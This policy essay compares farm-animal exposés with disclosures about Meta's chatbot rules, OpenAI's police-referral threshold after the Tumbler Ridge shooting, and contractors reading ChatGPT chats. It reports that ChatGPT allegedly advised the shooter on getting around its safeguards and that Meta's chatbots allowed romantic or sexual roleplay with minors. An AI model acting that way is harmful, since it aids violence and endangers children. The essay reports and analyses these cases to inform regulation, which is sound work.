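# When disclosures show that harmful AI practices are lawful

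## What a disclosure can show besides a broken rule

A disclosure brings information about an organisation's practice to the public or to an authority. It may come from a leak, a whistleblower, an undercover investigation, a court filing or the organisation's own report. The best-known disclosures reveal that somebody broke a law and hid it. Others reveal a practice that caused or seriously risked harm but broke no law in force. Several disclosures about artificial intelligence (AI) companies in 2025 and 2026 were of this second kind, and people disagree about what should follow from them. The problem is older than AI, as two videos from American farming show.

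On January 30, 2008, the Humane Society of the United States, an animal protection group, released undercover footage from the Westland/Hallmark slaughterhouse in Chino, California. The footage shows the plant's head pen manager using forklifts, electric prods and high-pressure hoses to force ailing cattle towards slaughter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Charges of meat plant cruelty filed*. The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat for the US Department of Agriculture, opened an investigation because of the video, according to its *Handling the Largest Meat Recall in U.S. History* (2008). Eighteen days after the release, the company recalled about 143 million pounds of beef, two years' worth of production.

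The legal ground for the recall was narrow. Cattle that cannot stand or walk are more likely than others to have mad cow disease. Under a July 2007 rule, if a cow passed inspection but went down before slaughter, the plant had to call an FSIS veterinarian, who decided case by case whether the animal could still become food. Westland/Hallmark did not always make that call, according to the FSIS recall notice, *California Firm Recalls Beef Products Derived from Non-Ambulatory Cattle* (2008).

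The other video dates from 2009, when an employee of Mercy for Animals, a Chicago campaign group, took a job at a Hy-Line North America hatchery in Iowa and filmed with a hidden camera for two weeks. The footage shows a worker sorting newly hatched chicks on a conveyor belt, and the males dropping alive into a grinder. Males of these breeds lay no eggs and grow too slowly to sell as meat. A trade group, the United Egg Producers, confirmed that the industry killed 200 million of them a year, according to the Associated Press' *Egg Hatchery Investigation*. Hy-Line answered that "instantaneous euthanasia" was standard practice. In a fuller version of the statement, quoted in The Tyee (2009), the company named the method, maceration, and said that veterinarians and scientists approved of it.

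Iowa law gave a prosecutor very little basis for a charge. Under the Iowa Legislature's *Injury to Livestock*, the chapter of the state code in force at the time, poultry counted as livestock, and killing livestock painfully was an offence only if done "in a manner inconsistent with customary animal husbandry practices". A method that a whole industry uses is clearly customary. Federal law offered no basis either. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonambulatory Livestock and the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act* (2009), the Humane Methods of Slaughter Act excludes poultry.

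### Four ways conduct can stand to a rule

The farm cases supply an example of each.

1. The conduct breaks a law or a binding rule in force when it took place. This is a violation. Westland/Hallmark's failure to call the veterinarian was one.
2. The conduct breaks the company's own promise. The hatchery video also showed a chick dying on the factory floor after falling through a sorting machine, and Hy-Line conceded that this appeared to violate its animal welfare policies. A company's policy has legal force only where a statute or a contract gives it some. But once the company has published the policy, outsiders can at least hold the conduct up against it.
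3. No law forbids the conduct. As far as federal slaughter law went, the grinder was in this position.
4. A law expressly permits the conduct. When FSIS later banned downer cattle from the general food supply, it kept an exception in plain words: a custom slaughterer could still kill an otherwise healthy downer and return the meat to the animal's owner for the owner's own use.

The line between the third and fourth cases follows an old distinction in philosophy between weak and strong permission. Georg Henrik von Wright, who founded the formal logic of obligation and permission in 1951, called an act weakly permitted if it is merely not forbidden, and strongly permitted only if a norm also covers it (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008, *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms*). Legislators may never have thought about a practice that is only weakly permitted, so a disclosure may be news to them.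 If they wrote a permission for it, they have already considered the matter, at least in outline, and a critic has to show that they chose badly or did not know the facts.

Iowa's statute falls between the two. Its drafters allowed whatever farmers customarily do, without mentioning grinders. Thirty states exempted standard agricultural practice from prosecution in this way, according to a Department of Agriculture count reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Agriculture industry defends itself over grisly Iowa chick video* (2009). Nathan Runkle, the director of Mercy for Animals, compared this to letting chemical companies decide how much toxic waste to dump in streams. Runkle was campaigning, but his comparison is partly fair, because where custom is the legal test, an industry's habits set the limits of the law. "This is standard practice" then becomes a legal defence as well as a public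 relations one.

On the day of a disclosure, it is often unclear which description fits. Prosecutors called their charges against the Chino pen manager unprecedented. After the video, California passed a law requiring slaughterhouses to humanely kill any downed animal immediately, effective January 1, 2009. Meat industry representatives challenged it, and on February 19 a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it in pig slaughterhouses. A video of a downed pig lying untended in a California pen would therefore have shown a violation in January, but by the end of February it would have shown something the state could not punish, at least until the court resolved the case.

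Whether conduct is legal also depends on where it happens. *Lawful but awful* (Passas, 2005) gives examples from business. When a federal law on hazardous waste took effect in the United States in the 1970s, the states defined "hazardous" differently, and companies shipped waste to states that did not regulate the substances in it. Bribing a foreign official was a serious crime in some countries and a tax-deductible expense in others. With good advice, a company can spread a transaction over several countries so that it breaks no law in any of them. Passas calls such conduct "crimes without lawbreaking" and proposes defining crime as avoidable and unnecessary harm that is serious enough to warrant state intervention and similar to acts that the countries concerned, or international law, already treat as criminal. This definition may help criminologists choose what to study, but it is less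 useful to someone holding a leaked document, who needs to know whether current law gives any official the power to act on it.

Passas also argues that harmful practices stay legal because industries with money and organisation block the rules that would restrain them. The support is mostly examples, chiefly tobacco but also factory farming of chickens and hogs. This surely explains some lawful harm, but the hatchery suggests that ignorance and the lack of a cheap alternative can also keep a practice legal, without much lobbying. Few people outside farming knew what happened to male chicks, and the egg producers' spokesman said there was no way to breed eggs that hatched only females.

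### Why the difference matters in practice

A violation comes with an enforcer, a penalty and usually a culprit. At Chino all three appeared quickly. FSIS suspended inspection, without which a slaughterhouse cannot lawfully operate. County prosecutors charged two workers. The pen manager got nine months in jail, which he could serve at weekends on work release, and the other worker got six months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Second man gets jail for cruelty*. The Humane Society sued under the False Claims Act, a federal law that lets a private party sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds. The government joined the suit. Westland agreed to a consent judgment for $155.68 million, and the company and its owner agreed to pay $240,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Suppliers of Beef to National School Lunch Program Settle Allegations*.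 The settlements came with no finding of liability. Throughout, officials had to decide only whether the plant had followed the rules, not whether slaughtering downed cattle was right.

The hatchery video prompted a debate about the rule itself. Runkle wanted federal law on the treatment of farm animals, and Mercy for Animals planned to ask the 50 largest grocery chains to print a warning about ground-up chicks on egg cartons. The egg producers' spokesman called the label proposal "almost a joke" and pointed out that the group opposes eating eggs at all. An animal welfare scientist at the American Veterinary Medical Association raised a stronger objection, that public revulsion might push hatcheries towards gas, and chicks might suffer more from gas than in the grinder because they resist its sedative effect. No official had a duty to settle these disputes about values, prices and alternatives.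 US hatcheries still grind or gas about 300 million male chicks a year, according to *Ending Male Chick Culling in the Egg Industry*, a page by the ASPCA, a campaign group.

The strength of the official response is a poor guide to the size of the harm. FSIS put the Chino recall in Class II, meaning there was only a remote probability that the beef would make anyone ill, and officials thought people had already eaten most of it. The video showed real cruelty, but only to some of the animals at one plant. The grinder routinely killed healthy chicks by the million. Anyone who thinks a chick's death matters even slightly would have trouble ranking the Chino case as graver.

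Finding a culprit can also draw attention away from the rule. After the recall, the Department of Agriculture's inspector general examined ten other plants and concluded that Chino did not reflect a systemic failure of inspection. The inspectors' union and a consumer group disputed the official account, alleging that inspectors at the plant had orders not to visit the cattle pens before slaughter. The Humane Society reported similar abuse at livestock markets in four states. The same inspector general had already reported problems in January 2006, after visits to 12 slaughter plants. At two of them, 20 of the 29 downers slaughtered had no paperwork showing an acute injury, which was then the only ground on which veterinarians could pass such animals. The weakness lay partly in this legal exception.

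In April 2008 three meat and dairy trade groups, hoping to rebuild confidence in the market, asked FSIS to drop the exception, and the agency did so in *Requirements for the Disposition of Cattle that Become Non-Ambulatory Disabled* (2009). So exposing a violation can also start an argument about the rule. This argument was easy to win because the industry had lost more from the scandal than it would lose from the ban.

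### The channels of disclosure

Information about a practice can come out in several ways. In a leak, someone passes internal material to outsiders without permission, often anonymously. A whistleblower is an insider who reveals something about an organisation's conduct that they think others should know. An undercover investigator gathers evidence while hiding their identity or purpose, for example by taking a job, as at the hatchery, or by opening a test account. Court filings can make internal documents public after one side in a lawsuit forces the other to hand them over. In an incident report, an organisation tells an authority or the public about an event that caused or could have caused harm, sometimes because a rule requires it. In an audit, someone who neither built nor runs a system or company examines it against stated criteria.

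What a disclosure reveals depends partly on who makes it. An auditor with a checklist of rules will mostly find violations. A whistleblower or an undercover investigator can apply a personal standard, which is how a grinder came to be filmed even though its use was customary.

The most common scholarly definition of whistleblowing covers lawful practices as well as illegal ones. Near and Miceli, in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985), define it as the disclosure, by current or former members of an organisation, of "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the control of their employers" to people or organisations that may be able to do something about them. By "illegitimate" they mean outside the authority that members and society accept an organisation as having, an idea they take from the sociologist Max Weber. Their example is requiring employees to buy the firm's products, which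 was once normal but stopped being acceptable when employees refused to go along. They concede that illegitimacy is "in the eye of the beholder", but they do not count merely suggesting improvements to a practice one dislikes as whistleblowing.

Near and Miceli divide whistleblowing into four decisions. The observer decides whether the practice is wrongful, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the practice, and then whether to punish the person who reported it. Each decision is harder when the harm is lawful. Observers are more likely to call a practice wrongful when the evidence is unambiguous and the conduct conflicts with their own values or the organisation's stated ones. With no statute to point to, they must rely on those values alone. Managers can sincerely believe that the practice is correct and the complaint frivolous. The law often protects employees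 who report lawful harm less than the definition of whistleblowing suggests, because many whistleblower statutes cover only reports of suspected violations or specified dangers.

AI produces many disclosures of lawful harm because practice changes faster than law and much of it is internal. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which covers the companies that train the most capable models, took effect only on January 1, 2026. Those companies had replaced their models several times in between. Instructions about what a chatbot may say, safety test results and logs of what a model did in a trial sit on company servers, and outsiders may learn of them only when somebody discloses them, as happened with Meta's rules for its chatbots. Older laws on fraud, negligence and consumer protection still apply to AI companies,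 so a practice can be illegal even if no AI statute covers it. Until a court has applied those laws to a given practice, the company and its critics may both be guessing about whether it was legal.

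## Three AI disclosures in which the rules allowed the harm

In August 2025, Reuters reported on Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, a document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Two disclosures about OpenAI followed in 2026, one about its decision not to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people and the other about contractors who read users' chats. In all three cases, people inside the company had largely done what its rules allowed.

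### Meta's chatbot standards

The document was more than 200 pages long. Staff and contractors used it to decide what behaviour was acceptable when they built and trained the Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to a Reuters story that Global News ran as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Reuters did not name its source, but Meta confirmed that the document was genuine.

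Under the standards, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and compliment a child's looks, but it could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. It could not give definitive medical advice in words such as "I recommend", but it could write an article falsely claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as a disclaimer said the claim was untrue. The drafters banned hate speech but made an exception for statements that demean people on the basis of protected characteristics. Their example of an acceptable request was a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

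Drawing lines like these requires thinking about particular cases, so the passage on children is unlikely to have been included by accident. However, people who approve a 200-page document may not read every example in it.

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, nevertheless called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters sent its questions. Stone added that other company policies already prohibited sexualised content about children, and he admitted that Meta had enforced them inconsistently. By this account, the standards contradicted Meta's own policies, but the people training the chatbots were working from the standards. Meta left unchanged other passages that Reuters had flagged, and it declined to share the revised document,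 so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted text.

Reuters did not identify a law that the standards broke. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, told Reuters that there is a difference between a platform letting a user post troubling material and producing the material itself. She thought the difference was clear morally and technically, but said that "legally we don't have the answers yet".

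Five months later, on January 26, 2026, a court filing in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general made public internal emails and messages that the state had obtained from Meta. LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* describes them. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic AI characters that were under 18, and the company's global safety head agreed. That March, two employees wrote that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had rejected parental controls for the chatbots and that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that users under 18 would be allowed to use. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, asked in an email whether Meta really wanted its products to be known for sexual interactions with teenagers.

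None of the documents cited in the filing is a message or memo by Zuckerberg, so his views come second-hand. Stone accused the state of cherry-picking and pointed out that, in the same messages, Zuckerberg wanted explicit chatbots kept away from younger users and adults blocked from creating underage romantic characters. Both sides could be right, since a policy could bar explicit talk with minors but tolerate romance. That would resemble the line in the leaked standards. The quoted messages do not mention the standards, so the resemblance is only suggestive, but it fits a deliberate choice better than a drafting error.

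Meta made its largest change the week before the filing came out. It said it had removed teenagers' access to AI characters entirely until it built a new version. Besides the Reuters story, the company faced pressure from the trial in New Mexico, which was due to start the following month.

### OpenAI's threshold for telling the police

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated abuse detection flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The conversations described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed them, and some saw "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account, kept the conversations and told nobody outside the company, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026).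 On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people: a parent and a half-brother at home, and five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school. Another 27 people were injured. Van Rootselaar died by suicide at the school.

The public learned of the flagged account within two weeks. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) carried OpenAI's confirmation that it had banned the user without referring them to the police. The Wall Street Journal was the first to report a more damaging fact, the disagreement among the staff.

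OpenAI's internal rule was to refer a user to the police only when the threat was credible and imminent, which a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold". According to The Next Web, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to Canadian ministers that the old rule required a user to discuss "the target, means, and timing" of planned violence. Someone who wrote at length about shooting people but never mentioned a place or a date would not have met this test. Such a test separates plans from fantasies, and most people who write violent scenes never hurt anyone. OpenAI also cited the risks of over-enforcement and the distress that an unannounced police visit can cause a young person.

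The employees who wanted to call the police may have thought that the conversations met the company's threshold for doing so, while their leaders thought otherwise. Their phrase, "an imminent risk", is close to the wording of the company's test. If the dispute was over how to apply the rule, the disclosure revealed a bad judgement as well as a bad rule. The public accounts do not establish whether it was, but OpenAI responded by changing the rule.

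No Canadian law required OpenAI to make a report. *The Tumbler Ridge Tragedy Reveals Canada's AI Regulation Failure* (Bélisle-Pipon, 2026) explains that Parliament had considered an AI act and an online harms act, but both bills died when it was prorogued in January 2025. That left only a voluntary code with no penalties. Bélisle-Pipon, who studies health ethics at Simon Fraser University, writes that therapists have a duty to warn when a patient credibly threatens an identifiable person, whereas OpenAI was obliged only to follow its own internal policy.

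Section 7(3)(e) of Canada's privacy law, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, lets a company disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. In von Wright's terms, the law strongly permitted OpenAI to call the police in an emergency and weakly permitted it to stay silent. Bélisle-Pipon argues that Parliament wrote the exception for clear-cut crises, and that a foreign company unsure whether a worrying chat qualifies will tend to do nothing. That is plausible in general, but it probably explains little here, because OpenAI later said it would refer the same account today, and Canada had not changed its privacy law in the meantime.

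After the shooting, OpenAI revised its threshold so that a user no longer has to discuss target, means and timing before the company will consider a referral. Mental health and behavioural experts help to assess flagged cases, and OpenAI has a direct contact at the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force. O'Leary wrote that under the new policy the company would have referred Van Rootselaar's conversations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in a letter dated April 23, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI's commitments did not go far enough. The commitments are also voluntary, so OpenAI can withdraw them. O'Leary described what a user no longer needs to say but not what is now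 enough for a referral, so outsiders have to guess.

In September 2026 Mark Follman, an editor at the American magazine Mother Jones, published the first account of what was in the chats. He had reviewed large parts of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT history, which covered two accounts because the shooter had opened a second one after the ban. The chats included discussions of firearms and explosives, long fantasies about mass killing and talk of becoming notorious. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that ChatGPT sometimes refused to engage but also advised the shooter on how to get around its safeguards. Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account, but the company declined to answer his questions. It had said earlier that it had improved its detection of people who return after a ban.

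Follman's question complicates the case against the threshold. In April The Next Web wrote that detection had worked and that the failure came afterwards. That was true of the first account, but if OpenAI never noticed the second, a lower threshold would not have helped, because employees would have had nothing to refer. Nobody can know, either, whether the police would have acted on a report in June 2025, or whether acting would have prevented the attack.

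British Columbia's attorney general responded to the new details within a day, saying she had asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). More details may follow, since OpenAI has lost a court bid to keep the logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*).

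### Bill C-34 and the missing duty to report

The federal government had already introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. In announcing it, the Government of Canada (2026) conceded that "very little" in current law required online services to prevent harm. The bill would cover social media and AI chatbots and create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission.

Its main rule for emergencies applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. The service must then interrupt the chat at once and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The law firm DLA Piper, in *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), calls this "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge. The rule might not have applied there, because the conversations that OpenAI flagged in June 2025 described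 scenarios, which do not necessarily express an intention. Even where the rule does apply, it requires the service to refer the user to help but not to tell anyone else about the threat.

As introduced, the bill does not appear to create a duty to tell the police. Chatbot operators would have to be transparent about their reporting thresholds in a crisis, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. The Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP about content suggesting that someone will kill or seriously harm another person, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. DLA Piper reads the bill's transparency duty as an obligation to publish policies and statistics rather than report incidents.

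Under the bill, OpenAI might keep much of its freedom to set the threshold, but having to publish it would be a real change. Before the shooting, outsiders had little chance to object that the company's test was too strict, because they did not know what it was. Companies may also be reluctant to ignore the Commission's guidelines, since it could fine an operator that broke the act up to C$10 million or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater.

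None of this is law yet. The House of Commons debated the bill in October, and its heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16 (Geist, *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, 2026). By December 5 the committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so the responsible minister, Marc Miller, will largely decide which amendments pass. Most of the argument so far has been about other parts of the bill, especially a ban on social media accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hateful content.

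Passing the bill would not be enough either, because it leaves many details to later regulations and the Commission does not yet exist. Opposition MP Jacob Mantle told the House that, by the government's estimates, it would take 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the Commission and publish its rules and guidance. Until then, OpenAI's promise to refer users like Van Rootselaar rests on its own policy, as did its earlier decision not to make a referral.

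### The people who read ChatGPT prompts

OpenAI also reads users' conversations to improve its models, a purpose unrelated to danger. On September 14, 2026, the technology news site 404 Media published leaked material on Project Lily, a programme in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, drew on instruction guides, Slack messages and actual prompts, which he did not quote, to protect his sources.

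A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads what the user wrote, which can be a whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want before rating and criticising a set of answers from ChatGPT. Some of the instructions serve goals that many of OpenAI's critics share, such as training the chatbot not to present itself as a person and to flatter users less. Several lawsuits have linked chatbot flattery to suicides.

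The dashboard hides the user's name, but a prompt can identify someone without it, because people tell ChatGPT about their health, work and relationships. Contractors also see a summary of the user's earlier questions above some prompts, and some of these summaries include where the person may live. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a model called Privacy Filter, which is meant to detect and remove personal information. The company acknowledges on its website that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and ambiguous private references. The guides tell contractors to escalate a task if they find personal information, so whoever wrote them evidently expected some to get through.

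In a narrow sense, OpenAI had told its users, because its help article on how it trains its models gives the basis for the practice. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Project Lily* that nobody hacked anything and no access control failed. Cornelißen also calls human rating of answers a standard part of training large language models, and thinks the programme was news because of its size and its use of real chats. Anthropic, a rival company, confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models. Hy-Line defended its grinder in much the same way, saying the method was normal in the industry.

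A help article informs only the people who read it, and Cox thinks that most of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users probably do not realise that a person may see their chats. His evidence is that someone who works with the prompts said users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing them, and that some users ask ChatGPT to keep what they write to itself. This evidence is thin, and a survey would be better, but people who ask a chatbot to keep a secret almost certainly do not understand that a stranger may be reading.

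OpenAI had been more open about reading chats for safety. It had publicly announced that it reviews chats when it detects users planning to hurt other people, which is how a dozen employees saw the Tumbler Ridge conversations. A user who knew about those safety checks could reasonably have assumed that no one else would read an ordinary chat about a divorce or an illness.

### When the rule is the news

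At the Chino slaughterhouse, the pen manager went to jail and the company could blame two workers. In the AI cases, there was no comparable person to blame. A contractor who approved a romantic reply to a child was following Meta's standards, OpenAI's leaders were applying the company's existing threshold, and the Project Lily reviewers were following their instruction guides. Dismissing any of them would not have changed the practice, because their replacements would have worked under the same rules.

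The companies responded very differently once their rules became public. Meta disowned the passages on children, so it never had to justify them. The argument moved to how the text had got into the document, and Meta could decline to comment on the race example, which is also hard to defend. OpenAI defended its caution about calling the police for a while, then rewrote the threshold and apologised. On Project Lily, it mainly described its privacy safeguards. This last response is the hardest to deal with for anyone who wants a rule changed, because a company that thinks its practice is sound hasn't admitted that anything needs correcting.

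The evidence of harm also varies. The Meta document shows what the company allowed, but not how often its chatbots flirted with children. The Wall Street Journal had, however, reported in April 2025 that the chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages. The deaths in Tumbler Ridge are certain, but their connection to OpenAI's silence is open to doubt. Project Lily exposes users to the risk that strangers will learn private things about them, even if nobody misuses what they read.

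The legality of all this is still disputed. New Mexico says that Meta failed to protect children from sexual material and propositions, which Meta denies. The mother of a girl wounded at Tumbler Ridge has sued OpenAI in British Columbia over the help that ChatGPT allegedly gave the shooter and the company's failure to warn. The most likely legal question about Project Lily is whether a help article gives people fair notice that contractors may read their chats. Only the absence of a duty to report threats is fairly clear, and a court could still find that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care under ordinary negligence law.

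## Three views on disclosing lawful harm

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the obvious proposal was to require AI companies to report violent threats to the police, which Canadian law did not do. The argument over this proposal is part of a wider disagreement. Some people think that duties to disclose, and protection for those who do, should cover only illegal conduct. Others think they should cover harmful conduct, whether or not it is legal. Still others think disclosure achieves little unless the law also limits what companies may do.

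### Keeping disclosure tied to the law

In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, told legislators they would oppose SB 53 unless it changed. Much of their letter appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's hearing. California already forbade employers to punish workers for reporting a suspected violation of the law. The groups wanted to keep protection limited to such reports, arguing that laws "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal" make clear who is protected. SB 53 would also protect some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The groups called these terms inherently subjective, especially in research, where experts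 may disagree about what is risky.

Fair notice matters to both sides of such a dispute. Suppose a company fires a researcher for passing on test results, and a court later finds that the danger was substantial. The company has broken a law whose scope it had to guess, and the researcher had to make the same guess before speaking up. Dissenting judges at the European Court of Human Rights raised a similar worry about legal certainty in Halet v. Luxembourg (2023), a case about leaked tax documents.

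The groups argued less convincingly that existing law already covered AI safety. They cited a California statute on unsafe working conditions, which protects people who complain about dangers to workers rather than to the public. They also cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which mainly covers reports of fraud against investors.

Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, made a similar complaint about vagueness on behalf of NetChoice, another trade association. The bill was New York's RAISE Act, which at that stage required developers to guard against "unreasonable risk" and "reasonably foreseeable" misuse. Hedger argued that nobody can foresee every misuse of a general-purpose model, and that carmakers are not liable when drivers speed. He also objected on free speech grounds that the bill would compel speech by making AI companies describe how they reduce critical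 harm. He relied on a 2024 ruling by a federal appeals court in California that making businesses give opinions on the potential harms of their websites compels speech. That court's rulings do not bind judges in New York. The objection is also weaker against a duty to report an event, which mostly calls for facts.

Lawmakers can fix some vagueness by redrafting. That December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with language nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She later signed the act, which Tech:NYC, a local industry body, welcomed in Samuels' *Tech:NYC Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act*.

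Confidentiality is a separate concern. SB 53 makes the largest developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The California groups warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain these summaries. This danger is serious for a document that explains how to defeat a safeguard, but much smaller for one like Meta's chatbot standards, which revealed a policy rather than a technical weakness.

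Companies also need their employees to be candid. Meta's head of child safety policy objected in writing to underage romantic characters, and OpenAI's staff argued over whether to call the police. If such exchanges regularly end up in newspapers, managers will have a reason to keep later ones off the record. Formal reporting can also take up time that safety staff need for other work. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched, said the RAISE Act's paperwork would "distract from existing risk identification and mitigation efforts".

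The last argument is about who decides what counts as harmful. In a joint letter on the RAISE Act, Chamber of Progress (2025) and other trade groups asked New York to enforce existing laws against harmful misuse and to regulate specific misuses, instead of regulating the underlying models in advance. Under this approach, elected legislators decide which practices to forbid after hearing from the people affected, and an employee with strong opinions cannot decide for them. This is persuasive where legislators have already considered the matter. California's legislature considered requiring independent audits from 2030 but dropped the requirement from SB 53, so a leak showing that a developer had no auditor would tell legislators little. But no legislature had considered Meta's rule on romantic chats with children, because hardly anyone outside the company knew about it.

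### The case against compelled threat reports

*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, by Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, applies several of these arguments to Tumbler Ridge. Diab wrote it for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions and internet providers to report child sexual abuse material. Diab argues that AI companies differ because they would have to predict what someone will do from what they type. People ask chatbots to help with crime novels and violent games, or simply vent. Professionals who assess threats look at intent, capability and inclination. They draw on a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, while an AI company usually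 has only the chat.

Diab expects that a legal duty would push companies to report doubtful cases, leaving the police to sort through them. As an invented example, suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 900 million users, or 900 people, is planning an attack. A system that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of everyone else would produce 810 correct reports and about 90,000 mistaken ones. Human reviewers could remove many of the mistakes. But if a company could be fined for missing an attacker but not for a false alarm, it would probably tell its reviewers to report anything doubtful.

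Users would be worse off too. Many people use chatbots to think through painful feelings, and Diab thinks they would change what they say, or stop using chatbots this way, if they believed any remark could bring the police. Some commentators have proposed sending reports to an independent body of threat assessors. Diab accepts that this could reduce over-reporting but objects that companies would still have to scan millions of private conversations. He would rather have governments negotiate voluntary standards with the companies, with help from police and mental health experts.

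However, OpenAI was already scanning conversations voluntarily, so part of the loss of privacy occurs under the voluntary approach too. Diab notes that police had made several mental health calls to the shooter's home and had seized guns there, which their lawful owner later petitioned to get back. Diab infers that the failure may have been more in crisis care than in AI regulation. But the same facts also support the case for reporting, because the police had much of the context OpenAI lacked, and a report would have let them combine it with what OpenAI had seen.

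Diab treats OpenAI as a company that merely sees fragments of text, which may also understate its responsibility. In September 2026, after media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, Prime Minister Mark Carney said that Parliament would address AI safety that fall (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). It was unclear whether he meant Bill C-34 or a new law. If the reports are right, OpenAI's duties as ChatGPT's maker matter at least as much as its duties as a witness.

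Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*, a post for a University of Minnesota law journal, starts from the same gap in the law but reaches the opposite conclusion. US law lets a provider hand over messages in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, but does not require it to. Van Dort would copy the American system for child exploitation material, under which a provider must report material it actually knows about but need not search for it. Threats would go to a tipline, where experts would decide whether to involve the police. This would take the hardest decisions away from companies, but Diab's main problem would remain. Images of child abuse are illegal in themselves, while someone would still have to judge whether a violent story is a plan. Van Dort concedes that the proposed law might not resolve a case as unclear as Tumbler Ridge.

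Diab's privacy argument is about users' information, so it doesn't justify keeping OpenAI's threshold for calling the police secret. Publishing the threshold would not expose anyone's chats. The best argument for secrecy is that a person planning an attack could learn what to leave out of their chats.

### Making harm the test

Whistleblower laws often protect only reports of violations, but as Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, nobody can report a violation "when no law exists to violate". Karl Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, and Abra Ganz works on AI policy at the think tank Pour Demain. Ganz and Koch would protect anyone who reasonably believes they are reporting a danger to public health, public safety or national security, however the danger arises. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind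 asked for something similar in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter.

In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, written for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Bullock and Arnold (2025) use the history of Napster to show how slowly the law can settle. When the file-sharing service started in 1999, its legality was unclear. By the time courts had ruled on it, new services were using slightly different technology, and lower courts at first found those services legal. The Supreme Court did not reverse those rulings until 2005, six years after Napster started, which is a very long time in AI development.

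Bullock and Arnold then imagine a company whose safety testers find that a new model, with a little manipulation, can carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to evade, releases the model and misdescribes the test results in public. A creative prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but the law might not have protected an employee who went to the government beforehand. SB 53 has since made part of this conduct illegal in California by barring large developers from making materially false statements about whether they follow their safety frameworks. But an honest company that released the same model with the same weak safeguards might still break no law.

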